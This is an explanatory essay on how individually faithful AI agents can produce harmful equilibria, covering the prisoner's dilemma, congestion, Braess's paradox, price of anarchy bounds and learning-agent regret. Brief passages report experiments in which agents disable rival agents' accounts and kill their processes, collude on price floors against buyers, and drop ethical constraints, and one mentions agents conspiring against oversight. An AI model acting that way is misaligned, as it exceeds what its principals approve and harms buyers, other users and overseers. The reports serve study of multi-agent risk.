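# Individually rational AI agents, harmful equilibria and the price of anarchy

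## How can agents that each do their job well produce a bad result together?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as booking tables, setting prices, or writing and running code. Most agents act for a person or organisation, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the agent's *principal*, a term from economics. Much safety research studies the alignment problem, which is how to make one agent do what its one principal wants. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares this problem to writing a contract, because no instruction covers every case and an agent may therefore pursue something its principal never meant.

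Even if every agent served its principal faithfully and competently, the agents would still share roads, servers and customers. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, can be used to analyze whether the agents' separate good work adds up to a good result.

The welfare theorems, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s and which Hadfield and Koh use as their benchmark, give some grounds for optimism. They describe markets in which self-interested trading leads to an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. But the theorems assume that no trader can move prices alone and that prices reflect every effect of a trade. An *externality*, a cost or benefit to others that an agent does not take into account when it acts, breaks the second assumption.

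### One queue, two clients

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an online service with limited capacity that many AI assistants call on behalf of different users. If too many assistants take capacity for their own users, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants can't negotiate because they are anonymous to one another.

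In a version of this with two clients, Ana and Ben each have an agent that can either hold back or flood the service with requests. The table shows how many hours each client waits for each pair of choices, with Ana's wait first.

| | Ben's agent holds back | Ben's agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent holds back** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Ana's agent floods** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in the field. The numbers come from the version that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to test language models, with each payoff subtracted from three to give a waiting time.

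By flooding, Ana's agent cuts her wait from one hour to none if Ben's agent holds back, and from three hours to two if Ben's agent also floods. So whatever Ben's agent does, flooding is her agent's *best response*, the choice that serves its principal best given what everyone else does. The same is true for Ben's agent. Both agents therefore flood and both clients wait two hours, although each would have waited only one if both agents had held back. Neither agent can shorten its own client's wait by changing its strategy alone. Game theorists call a set of strategies with that property, one per agent, a *Nash equilibrium*, and this game has only one.

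Flooding saves an agent's own client one hour but makes the other client wait two hours longer. Those two hours are the externality. The *social cost* here is the total wait of everyone the analyst decides to count. It is four hours at the equilibrium and two at best, and the ratio of these totals is called the price of anarchy.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six recent language models on four dilemmas of this kind. In single-shot play, all six took the selfish option throughout, regardless of model size or the use of extended reasoning.

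Larger groups make restraint still less attractive. In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues use, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles every contribution and splits the proceeds equally among all players. Everyone gets two units if all contribute and one if nobody does. A contributor gets back half a unit from their own contribution in a group of four, but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64.

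### Looking for the broken part

A system can fail its *specification*, a precise statement of what it must do or must never do, even when every component meets its own. A reasonable specification for Ana's agent is "make Ana's wait as short as possible, given what the other agent does", and likewise for Ben's. A reasonable one for the whole system is "no client waits more than an hour". When both agents flood, both meet their specifications but some clients wait more than an hour, so an engineer looking for the cause by checking each agent against its specification would not find it.

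If an auditor tests the agents one at a time, both pass only in the bad outcome, where both flood. When both hold back and the system works as intended, the auditor will report a defect in Ana's agent, because it could have spared her another hour by flooding.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates two problems: control, whether each agent competently acts on its principal's preferences, and cooperation, whether the agents work well together. It proves that even with perfect control, the only equilibrium of a two-player game can lose nearly all of the difference between everyone's best outcome and everyone's worst. Changing the waiting times in the queue example shows how. Suppose both clients wait one minute if both agents hold back and 179 minutes if both flood. If only one floods, its client doesn't wait at all and the other waits 180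 minutes. Flooding saves an agent's own client one minute whatever the other agent does, so both agents flood. Each client then waits 178 minutes longer than if both had held back, a loss of about 99% of the possible 180-minute range.

Agents can also produce a bad result when their principals want nearly the same thing. Sourbut and colleagues show that the loss can stay close to total even as the agents' preferences become almost identical. The traveller's dilemma, another game in *CoopEval*, is an example. Two players each name a price and both receive the lower one, with $2 transferred from the higher bidder to the lower. If both name $5, both get $5. But naming $4 against $5 earns $6, so each player has reason to undercut. The same reasoning applies at $4 and $3, until both name the $2 minimum. If the top price is raised to $100, the equilibrium is still $2 each, even though both players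 would be far better off with high prices and the bonus is now trivial by comparison.

Even an assistant that knows Ana doesn't want the service clogged would leave her worse off by holding back while Ben's agent keeps flooding it. Her wait would rise from two hours to three, although the total would fall from four hours to three. Willis and colleagues simulated what such incentives do to a population of 512 users who tend to copy the assistants of better-earning peers. In the larger groups, the population drifted to mostly selfish assistants and low total welfare. The simulation used strategies that three small commercial models wrote in advance. It indicates which way these incentives push, but doesn't predict when real deployments might follow.

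Some group failures do come from a faulty agent. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 business and software tasks. The teams met more of the business goals but did worse on ethics. The transcripts suggest that sub-agents working on a narrow piece of the job dropped the ethical constraints, and better-behaved colleagues failed to correct them. An investigator could in principle find that fault, and a better sub-agent would fix it.

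Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites this study among several to support the claim that alignment "does not compose" from parts to wholes, but concedes that none of them establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. So the experiments do not show that perfectly aligned agents can produce a bad result together, and the argument that they can rests mainly on the arithmetic above. Großmann also warns against treating every harmful outcome as proof that some system was misaligned. Courts judge negligence by what the actor could have known at the time, and Großmann wants alignment judged the same way, against a target fixed in advance.

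The 15 simulated scenarios in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the pure case. Where agents competed for customers or cheap computing power, the researchers conclude that the harm came from agents adapting strategically to incentives, and they rule out a single agent's error as the cause. Telling the agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion was often not enough when the rules still rewarded unfairness or collusion.

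### Who pays: congestion, arms races and collusion

Harmful equilibria differ in who bears the cost, and three patterns cover most of the cases that matter for AI agents.

In *congestion*, principals harm one another through something they share, as in Ana and Ben's queue. Sourbut and colleagues give another example, in which two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 to the passenger and a coast road worth 2. If both take the motorway, traffic cuts its value to 3 each, and if both take the coast road, its value drops to 0. Each car's passenger does better on the motorway whatever the other car does, so both cars take it, for a total of 6. Sending one car along the coast road would raise the total to 8, but its passenger would get only 2. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managing job queues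 on a system with limited bandwidth set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs.

*Arms races* waste the principals' effort. Each agent works to get ahead, the others match it, and everyone ends up roughly where they started. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical retailer with two agents, one judged on keeping products in stock and the other on keeping cash out of unsold goods. The stock agent orders three months of buffer stock. The cash agent delays the orders, so the stock agent marks them all "critical". The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts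 and has random shortages and gluts. The example shows that having a single owner doesn't prevent an arms race if that owner gives the agents conflicting targets.

When Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, the agents disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that killed rival processes. This is a less clean example because the agents not only had incompatible orders but also behaved in ways few principals would have approved of.

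*Collusion* is the opposite case, because the principals gain and outsiders lose. The original payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma can be read as profits for two sellers. If both keep prices high, each earns 2. If only one undercuts, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. If both undercut, each earns 1. In a single round, undercutting is the best response, so buyers get low prices. The dilemma protects buyers here, and they are harmed when the agents find a way to keep prices high together.

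Sellers can keep prices high if they compete repeatedly. Suppose that after every round there is a chance *d* of another, and that each seller keeps its price high until the other undercuts, then undercuts for good. A seller that keeps its price high earns 2 a round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *d*). One that undercuts earns 3 once and 1 a round afterwards, for an expected total of 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the price high earns at least as much when *d* is at least one half, so high prices are then an equilibrium too.

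In Anthropic's simulated markets, three to eight profit-maximising agents with identical costs agreed on explicit price floors by the third round when they had a private channel. Without a direct channel, they used a public listings board to match prices to the penny. If only the sellers' interests count, this is the best possible result. Social cost includes the harm only if the analyst counts the buyers, so a definition that leaves open who counts needs to be used carefully.

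### When somebody could do better alone

A bad joint result is not always an equilibrium. In a simple coordination failure, at least one agent could get a better result for its own principal by changing its choice, but doesn't do so.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), fifty agents running on a GPT model chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds, and travel time rose steadily with a road's share of the traffic. Agents that knew only their own past travel times nearly all switched roads together every morning, so the average trip took 96 minutes. A short broadcast tip brought the roads close to balance, but adding one warning sentence to the tip kept most of the agents on one road. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road spends 95.2 minutes and would spend 26.4 if it alone switched. Those figures imply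 that at an even split every trip would take 60 minutes, and an agent that switched alone would take about a minute and a half longer.

The even split is an equilibrium and the jam is not. In the jam, 47 agents are each failing their own principals by more than an hour, and anyone checking them one by one would notice. Agents that responded better to the traffic would clear it. Ana's and Ben's agents are already responding as well as they can, so making them more skilful changes nothing. The remedy there has to come from what the agents are asked to do, or from the rules of the queue. (Agents that learn by trial and error may never settle at an equilibrium, and theorists judge them by *regret*, how much better they would have done in hindsight with other choices.)

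Hammond and colleagues instead sort failures by the agents' objectives. *Miscoordination* happens between agents with the same objective. In one of their tests, one driving model learned the United States convention for making way for an ambulance and another learned the opposite convention, from India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. *Conflict* happens when agents with different but overlapping objectives end up off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one of them better off and none worse off. *Collusion* is cooperation that others do not want, such as sellers fixing prices or agents conspiring against the systems meant to oversee them.

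Congestion and arms races mostly fall under conflict, but the fit is loose. The two cars on the motorway get 3 each, and no other single choice of routes is better for both passengers. This outcome would count as conflict only if the cars could take turns, for an average of 4 each, although its social cost is too high either way. The traffic jam is not miscoordination in this sense either, because the drivers have similar goals but not a shared one. Each wants a short trip for its own passenger. Miscoordination can also be an equilibrium, since if everyone has settled on the worse of two conventions, nobody gains by abandoning it alone.

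Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and predicting one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' aims are at odds with the desired outcome and more capable agents may make the result worse.

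## What does the price of anarchy measure, and how is it calculated?

The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest social cost that any combination of choices could achieve. In Ana and Ben's queue, the price of anarchy is four hours divided by two hours, or 2. A ratio of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is as good as anything a central planner could arrange.

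In the variant of the queue with waits of one minute and 179 minutes, the ratio is 179. Other waiting times would make it higher, so no useful limit holds for all games. Theorists therefore choose a class of games, such as road networks whose travel times rise in a certain way, and look for the largest ratio that any game in the class can have. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) defines the price of anarchy for a class in this way, and most published figures are for a class rather than a single game.

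*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed the ratio to measure how much performance the internet loses because no authority runs it. Computer scientists already had ratios for the losses caused by limited computing power and by limited information about the future. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted one for a lack of coordination. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, but they used the worst because, in their view, using the best assumes some implicit coordination.

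Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's model has several agents, each sending some traffic over one of several identical links. An agent's delay is the total traffic on its link, and the social cost is the expected traffic on the busiest link. With two links and two agents that each send one unit, it is an equilibrium for both agents to choose a link by tossing a coin, because each link is then equally likely to hold the other agent's traffic and neither agent gains by favouring one. Half the time the agents choose the same link and it carries two units. Otherwise, each link carries one. The expected cost is 1.5 and the best possible is 1, so the ratio is 3/2. They proved that with two identical links the ratio never exceeds 3/2, however many agents share them.

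Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou originally called their measure the "coordination ratio". Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, credit the name "price of anarchy" to Papadimitriou, who introduced it in 2001. The journal version of *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) uses the new name in its abstract.

### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002) works through a modern version. One unit of traffic has to get from one town to another, with so many drivers that no single one makes a noticeable difference. They can take a wide road, which takes an hour however many drivers use it, or a narrow road, which takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the traffic uses it.

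The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so no driver has a reason to choose the wide one. At equilibrium everybody takes the narrow road, so *x* is 1, every trip takes an hour, and the total cost is 1.

A planner who sends a fraction *x* along the narrow road and the rest along the wide one gets a total cost of

*x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1 = *x*² − *x* + 1.

The average travel time is smallest at *x* = 1/2, where it equals 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers still spend an hour, and the other half now spend thirty minutes. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

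The difference comes from an externality. An extra driver on the narrow road spends *x* hours there and slows the drivers already on it by a total of another *x* hours. The trip therefore adds 2*x* hours to everyone's combined travel time, but the driver compares only their own *x* hours with the hour on the wide road. At the equilibrium, each driver on the narrow road adds two hours to the total and saves no time over the wide road. The planner moves drivers to the wide road until 2*x* equals 1. Congestion tolls are based on the idea of charging drivers for the *x* hours of delay they cause others. Economists understood this externality long before anyone measured it. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) traces the observation that road users do not pay for their external costs back to Dupuit in 1849.

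### Braess's paradox

Braess's paradox is that giving drivers an extra option can make all of them worse off. Roughgarden and Tardos illustrate it with one unit of traffic and two routes. The northern route is a narrow road, which takes *x* hours when *x* units of traffic use it, followed by a wide road that always takes one hour. The southern route has the wide road first and the narrow road second. Half the traffic takes each route, so every trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 hours. This split is an equilibrium, and a planner could not do better.

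Now a new link opens that takes no time to cross. It runs from the middle of the northern route to the middle of the southern one, so a driver can use both narrow roads and skip both wide ones. The first driver to try this spends half an hour on each narrow road and arrives after one hour instead of one and a half. Other drivers follow, and nobody has a reason to go back because a narrow road never takes longer than a wide one. At the new equilibrium, every driver uses both narrow roads, each road takes an hour, and every trip takes two hours.

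A driver who returns to an old route saves no time, because that route still includes one crowded narrow road and one wide road, which together take two hours. If everyone ignored the link, every trip would again take 1.5 hours. The price of anarchy is 2 divided by 1.5, or 4/3 again.

The effect also occurs outside traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a device by Cohen and Horowitz in which a weight hangs from strings and springs, and cutting a taut string makes the weight rise. The string corresponds to the new link.

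### How large can the ratio get?

Both examples give 4/3 because that is the maximum. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy cannot exceed 4/3 in a network of any size or layout, assuming that each user controls a negligible share of the traffic and that the time on each road is a straight-line function of its traffic, *ax* + *b*, with neither *a* nor *b* negative.

The proof starts from the equilibrium and halves the traffic on every road.

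1. At half the load, the full cost of one more driver on a road is 2*a*(*x*/2) + *b*. That equals *ax* + *b*, the time a driver spends on the same road at the equilibrium. Drivers at an equilibrium are already on their quickest routes, so the halved pattern is the best way to route half the traffic.
2. The halved pattern costs at least a quarter of the equilibrium total, because halving *x* cuts *ax*² to a quarter and *bx* to a half.
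3. Each driver in the remaining half adds at least the equilibrium travel time to the total, so together they add at least half of the equilibrium total.

Any routing of all the traffic therefore costs at least 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 as much as the equilibrium. Correa and colleagues call it a "welcome surprise" that selfish traffic is this close to optimal.

This surprising result depends on travel times rising linearly with traffic. If the narrow road in Pigou's example takes *x*¹⁰ hours instead of *x*, it stays fast until it is nearly full and then slows abruptly. At equilibrium, all drivers still take it and spend an hour there. If about a fifth of them took the wide road, the rest would finish in under six minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. Roughgarden calculated the exact maximum ratios for many tiny users, which are 1.63 when travel times can rise with the square of traffic and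 1.90 when they can rise with the cube. For higher powers *p*, the maximum grows roughly like *p* divided by its logarithm, so the ratio has no upper bound if the power is unlimited.

Roughgarden also proved that these figures don't depend on the shape of the network. For any class of cost functions that includes constant ones, two parallel roads are enough to produce the worst ratio, or come arbitrarily close to it. So an engineer can judge how much selfish routing could increase total delay by looking at how sharply delays rise under load, however complicated the network is.

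Server delays rise very sharply near full capacity. For a standard model of a queue, in which the delay is one divided by the spare capacity, Roughgarden's formula for the ceiling is

½ (1 + √(*u* / (*u* − *R*))),

where *u* is the capacity of the smallest server and *R* the most traffic that all users together can send. If the traffic is at most half of *u*, selfish routing can add about 21% to total delay. At 90% of *u* the ratio can reach 2.1, and at 99% it can reach 5.5.

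Roughgarden and Tardos prove one guarantee that holds however steeply delays rise with traffic. As long as delays change continuously and never fall as traffic rises, the total delay at an equilibrium is no more than the lowest total delay a planner could achieve when routing twice as much traffic.

A few dozen AI agents calling the same service do not fit the assumption of negligible users, because one more request from any of them changes the delay. The model for that case is the *congestion game*, in which each of a finite number of agents picks some resources, and the cost of a resource depends on how many agents use it. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, proved that with straight-line costs the ceiling is 5/2. (Their inequality later grew into a general method called smoothness, which also covers agents that are still learning.)

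Three agents are enough to reach a price of anarchy of 5/2. In this example, the agents are arranged in a circle and each has two servers, A and B. The delay at a server, in seconds, equals the number of agents using it. An agent can do its job using either its own A and B, or the A servers of both other agents and the B server of the next agent in the circle.

If all three agents work directly, each has two servers to itself and waits two seconds. If all three go the long way round, every A server has two users and every B server has one, so each agent waits 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 seconds. An agent that switched to its own servers would find two others on its A server and one on its B server, and would wait 3 + 2 = 5 seconds, so it has no reason to switch. The long way round is therefore an equilibrium, and the ratio of the two waits is 5/2.

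Delays that rise more steeply with traffic also do much more damage here than when users are tiny. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias show that when delay grows as traffic to the power *p*, the upper bound on the price of anarchy grows roughly like *p* to the power *p*.

### The best equilibrium instead of the worst

In the server example, working directly is also an equilibrium, because an agent that left its own servers while the other two stayed on theirs would wait six seconds instead of two. So the game has one equilibrium in which agents wait two and a half times as long as necessary and another that is optimal.

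The *price of stability* is the social cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable social cost. In the server example it is 1. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) proved in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* that, across all congestion games with straight-line costs, it is at most 1.6 and can be as high as 1.577.

The price of stability matters most when somebody can choose where the agents start, as the designer of a communication protocol or the operator of an agent platform often can. No agent has a reason to abandon a default that is an equilibrium, so the designer can make the best equilibrium the default. When the price of stability is above 1, even that default has a higher total cost than the best possible outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma and in Pigou's example, every equilibrium has the same cost, so the price of stability equals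 the price of anarchy and choosing a different equilibrium as the default doesn't help.

The bad equilibrium among the servers is also precarious, since each agent waits five seconds whether it stays or switches. Hill and colleagues prove that in every congestion game whose price of anarchy reaches the ceiling for its class, with or without tolls, all the agents are indifferent between their choices at the worst equilibrium and their choices in the optimal arrangement. They also show that if agents would lose a lot by switching to their part of the optimal arrangement, the equilibrium must be fairly efficient. An operator who sees that agents strongly prefer their current choices can therefore be somewhat reassured, and one who sees indifference may be able to shift the agents with a small incentive.

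This reassurance applies only to congestion games. In Ana and Ben's queue, each agent would lose a full hour if it alone held back, so it strongly prefers flooding, yet the ratio is still 2.

### Who is counted

Every ratio so far counts only the costs to the agents' own principals. That is reasonable for drivers on a road, who together bear all the delay they cause, but badly misleading for sellers, who also impose costs on buyers.

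In a market where the number of units sold is 1 minus the price and production costs nothing, two sellers who compete on price (Bertrand competition) undercut each other until the price is 0. If they collude perfectly, they maximise their joint profit, which is the price *p* times the 1 − *p* units sold, by charging *p* = 1/2. The buyers' gain is the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay.

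| | Buyers' gain | Sellers' profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition (price 0)** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Collusion (price 1/2)** | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

If welfare includes both buyers and sellers, competition is the best possible outcome, and collusion is worse by a factor of 1/2 ÷ 3/8 = 4/3. An analyst who computed the price of anarchy over only the sellers, who are the pricing agents' principals, would instead rate collusion as the best possible outcome and competition as the worst, because competition leaves sellers with no profit.

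Total welfare counts both buyers and sellers, so it leaves out most of the harm that collusion does to buyers. Buyers lose 3/8, but 1/4 goes to the sellers as profit and cancels out in the total. Only the remaining 1/8 appears as lost welfare, from buyers who would have bought at a lower price and now go without.

Real markets have the same structure. *Industry Dynamics with Cartels* (2024) models what would have happened if container shipping lines had colluded fully between 1973 and 1983. The lines' surplus rises by about 4–18% across the markets studied and their customers' surplus falls by 3–7%, while combined surplus falls by only 2–5%. Entry and shipbuilding costs also rise, and net social welfare, which includes them, falls by 8.4% in the transpacific market and 35.2% in the transatlantic one. The same cartel can therefore appear to do slight or severe damage, depending on which gains,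 losses and costs are counted.

Leaving a group out of the price of anarchy calculation can be harmless. *Popularity in location games* (2024) counts only consumers because the firms' total payoff in its model is always 1. Leaving a group out needs a reason of that sort, and the choice deserves scrutiny in work on AI agents.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which AI agents bid to answer each user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers the prompt and earns a reward for quality. An agent that bids its full value makes no profit, so agents bid less, and the agent best suited to a prompt may lose it to a worse one that reduced its bid by less. The paper inverts the ratio, dividing welfare at the worst equilibrium by the best achievable welfare. This ratio can fall to about 63%,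 equivalent to a price of anarchy of 1.58.

The 63% guarantee covers the worst case over all possible markets. Trivedi and colleagues show that close competition improves it, raising it to 82% if a second agent always values the prompt at half of the expected top value or more. In their simulations of a market for prompts, the losses were often much smaller than the worst case.

Trivedi and colleagues measure welfare as the bidders' surplus plus the platform's revenue. They account for users only by assuming that a response is worth exactly what users pay for it, so users' gain is always zero. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, and the bounds are correct for what the agents and the platform earn together. However, they cannot show whether users get a good deal, since no outcome in the model could make users better or worse off. The measure also leaves out externalities, such as an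 agent slipping an advertisement into its answer.

### What a good ratio does not guarantee

A low price of anarchy limits the damage at an equilibrium, but agents may not reach one. In the experiment with fifty GPT agents and two identical roads, an even split is both an equilibrium and the best possible outcome, so the ratio at that equilibrium is 1. The agents that knew only their own past travel times still jammed one road. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou conceded in 1999 that agents may have trouble reaching a Nash equilibrium without coordination. When there are several equilibria, as with the three agents and their servers, knowing the ratio also doesn't help predict which one will occur.

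The ratio depends on which costs the analyst includes. If Ana's and Ben's jobs each take eight hours to run once they reach the front of the queue, and the analyst includes that time, the totals become 20 hours against 18. The ratio drops from 2 to 1.11, although the agents face the same choice and waste the same two hours. Subtracting a fixed cost raises the ratio instead. The 5/2 ceiling requires that neither *a* nor *b* in the cost formula *ax* + *b* is negative. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that if *b* can be negative, as it may well be when someone fits a line to measured delays, the ratio has no ceiling, even when every delay that can occur is positive. This can happen with just two agents who have two options each. These shifts in cost don't change the agents' incentives, so comparing two systems by their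 ratios is meaningful only if both include the same fixed costs.

A ratio of totals also does not show who bears the loss. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias construct a network equivalent to a long-distance driver crossing a row of towns. In an example with ten towns, each town has nine local drivers who also need to cross it. Every town has one short road, where the trip takes one minute for each car using it, and nine empty detours that each take a lone driver ten minutes.

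At one equilibrium everybody takes the short roads. Each road has ten cars on it and takes ten minutes. A detour would also take a local driver ten minutes, so the local drivers lose nothing by crowding the short roads. But they delay the long-distance driver in every town, and that driver spends 100 minutes. The total for all 91 drivers is 1,000 minutes, against a lowest possible total of 750, so the price of anarchy by that measure is at least 4/3, which looks mild. If the analyst instead defines the social cost as the worst-off driver's time, it is 100 minutes against a possible 10. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias prove that this second ratio can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of drivers, while the ratio of totals never exceeds 5/2.

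## Do the guarantees hold for agents that are still learning?

The upper bounds on the price of anarchy apply to agents that have reached an equilibrium, but agents in use rarely start in one. An assistant that calls the same service thousands of times a day adjusts to the delays it encounters, while other assistants adjust to it. Theorists therefore look for guarantees that cover the whole history of play, including the rounds in which agents are still making mistakes.

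### Two kinds of regret

An agent's *external regret* is its total cost over all rounds minus the total cost it would have had with the single best fixed action, if everyone else had behaved as they did. Suppose an agent waits 900 seconds over 500 rounds, and would have waited 700 if it had always used server 3, its best fixed choice. Its external regret is 200 seconds, or 0.4 seconds a round. A learning rule has *no external regret* if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as play goes on, whatever the other agents do.

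*Swap regret*, also called calibrated regret, is a stricter test. It compares the agent's results with those it would have had by consistently replacing each action with another, for example by using server 4 every time it had used server 3.

Piliouras and colleagues give an example in which agents have swap regret but no external regret. Two agents share two servers, and the delay at a server, in seconds, equals the number of agents using it. Each agent can also add a pointless step that takes, say, another 0.4 seconds. The agents alternate between the servers and never share one, but both always add the pointless step, so each spends 1.4 seconds a round. Neither has any external regret, because an agent that stayed on one server and skipped the step would have shared it with the other agent half the time and averaged 1.5 seconds. But each has a swap regret of 0.4 seconds a round, because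 it could have used the same servers in the same order without the step.

Each kind of regret corresponds to a kind of equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if no agent, after hearing its part, can expect to gain by doing something else. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no agent can expect to gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing its part. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

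Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, illustrates the difference with four agents and six servers, numbered 0 to 5, whose delays again equal their number of users. The mediator always puts two agents on one server and one agent on each of two others, chosen at random. An agent sent to server 2 has a 50% chance of sharing it, so it expects to wait 1.5 seconds. It would expect the same wait on any other server, so this is a correlated equilibrium. If the mediator instead uses either only the even-numbered servers or only the odd-numbered ones, an agent sent to server 2 knows that server 3 is empty and could cut its wait to one second by going there. An agent that always used server 3 would still wait 1.5 seconds on average, so the pattern remains a coarse correlated equilibrium. Both patterns are wasteful because each agent could have had its own server.

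Learning agents don't need a mediator to coordinate their play, because their shared history can do it. If every agent's average external regret goes to zero, the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. If every agent's average swap regret goes to zero, it approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Neither condition guarantees that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium.

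The best-known rule of the first kind is *multiplicative weights*. An agent keeps a probability for each action. After each round, it multiplies each probability by a factor that is smaller the more the action would have cost in that round, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Other efficient rules keep swap regret low. For the best rules of either kind, total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing four times as long halves the average regret per round.

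With only two actions, low external regret is enough for low swap regret, because the only extra replacement is exchanging the two actions, and the regret for that is the sum of the two external regrets. With three actions, low external regret is not enough. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights keeps external regret low but not swap regret.

### A three-line proof that covers learners

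Roughgarden's paper shows that many ceilings on the price of anarchy extend to learning agents without any loss. It rests on a condition called *smoothness*. Write *s* for what the agents are currently doing, *s*\* for the best possible arrangement, *C*ᵢ for the cost to agent *i* and *C* for the total. Now let one agent at a time switch to its part of *s*\* while everybody else carries on as before, and add up what each agent would pay in its own switch. A game is smooth, with parameters λ and μ, if for every *s* and *s*\* that sum is at most

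λ *C*(*s*\*) + μ *C*(*s*).

Small values of λ and μ mean that the other agents cannot do much harm to an agent that is alone in doing its part of the optimal arrangement. If *s* is a Nash equilibrium, the proof of the upper bound takes three lines.

1. *C*(*s*) is the sum of all the *C*ᵢ(*s*), by definition.
2. That sum is at most the sum of what the agents would pay in their separate switches to *s*\*, because at an equilibrium no agent gains by switching alone.
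3. The sum over the switches is at most λ *C*(*s*\*) + μ *C*(*s*), because the game is smooth.

Subtracting μ *C*(*s*) from both sides gives (1 − μ) *C*(*s*) ≤ λ *C*(*s*\*), so if μ is below 1, the equilibrium costs at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum.

Congestion games with straight-line costs are smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, and 5/3 divided by 2/3 is the familiar 5/2. The two fractions come from looking at one server at a time. Suppose that *z* agents use a server now and *y* agents would use it in the optimal arrangement. An agent that switches to it alone finds at most *z* + 1 agents there, counting itself, so the switches cost at most *y*(*z* + 1) at that server. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias had noticed that for whole numbers

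*y*(*z* + 1) ≤ (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*z*².

Here *y*² is the total delay at the server in the optimal arrangement and *z*² is the total delay now. Summing over all the servers gives the smoothness condition. If the delay is *ax* + *b* instead of *x*, the same step works provided neither *a* nor *b* is negative.

The two sides of the inequality are equal for the three agents whose worst equilibrium has a total wait 5/2 times the optimum. Each waits five seconds going the long way round, 15 in total, and would also wait five seconds after switching alone. The best total is six. The right-hand side is 5/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 15 = 15, which equals the sum of the three waits when each agent switches alone, so every step of the proof holds with equality.

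Only line 2 uses the fact that the agents are at an equilibrium, and it compares each agent's cost with just one alternative, its fixed part of *s*\*. An agent with no external regret has done about as well, on average, as it would have done with any fixed action, including that one. So the same three lines hold for costs averaged over a long history, with a correction for whatever regret remains. For straight-line costs the result is

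average total cost ≤ 2.5 × optimum + 1.5 × *R*,

where *R* is the sum of the agents' average regrets per round. As *R* fades, the ceiling returns to 5/2. It makes no difference which learning rules the agents use, whether they all use the same one or whether they ever settle down. Roughgarden credits Blum and co-authors with the first bounds of this kind, which they called the "price of total anarchy".

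A weaker guarantee also holds for agents that respond imperfectly. If each agent's cost is at most 10% above the lowest it could get by switching alone, the upper bound on the price of anarchy rises from 2.5 to about 2.9.

Not every game is smooth. When agents build a network by choosing whom to connect to, one agent's switch can disconnect the network and make costs infinite, so no values of λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition. Smoothness proofs can also give a ceiling that is too high for equilibria without randomisation. When every agent picks a single server from the same list, with straight-line delays, the ceiling for those equilibria is 4/3, but a smoothness proof cannot establish it because its ceiling must also cover agents that randomise, who can do worse. For congestion games as a whole, however, Roughgarden proves that smoothness always gives the best possible ceiling for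 a class of cost functions, so the worst case for learners is no worse than the worst case for agents at an equilibrium.

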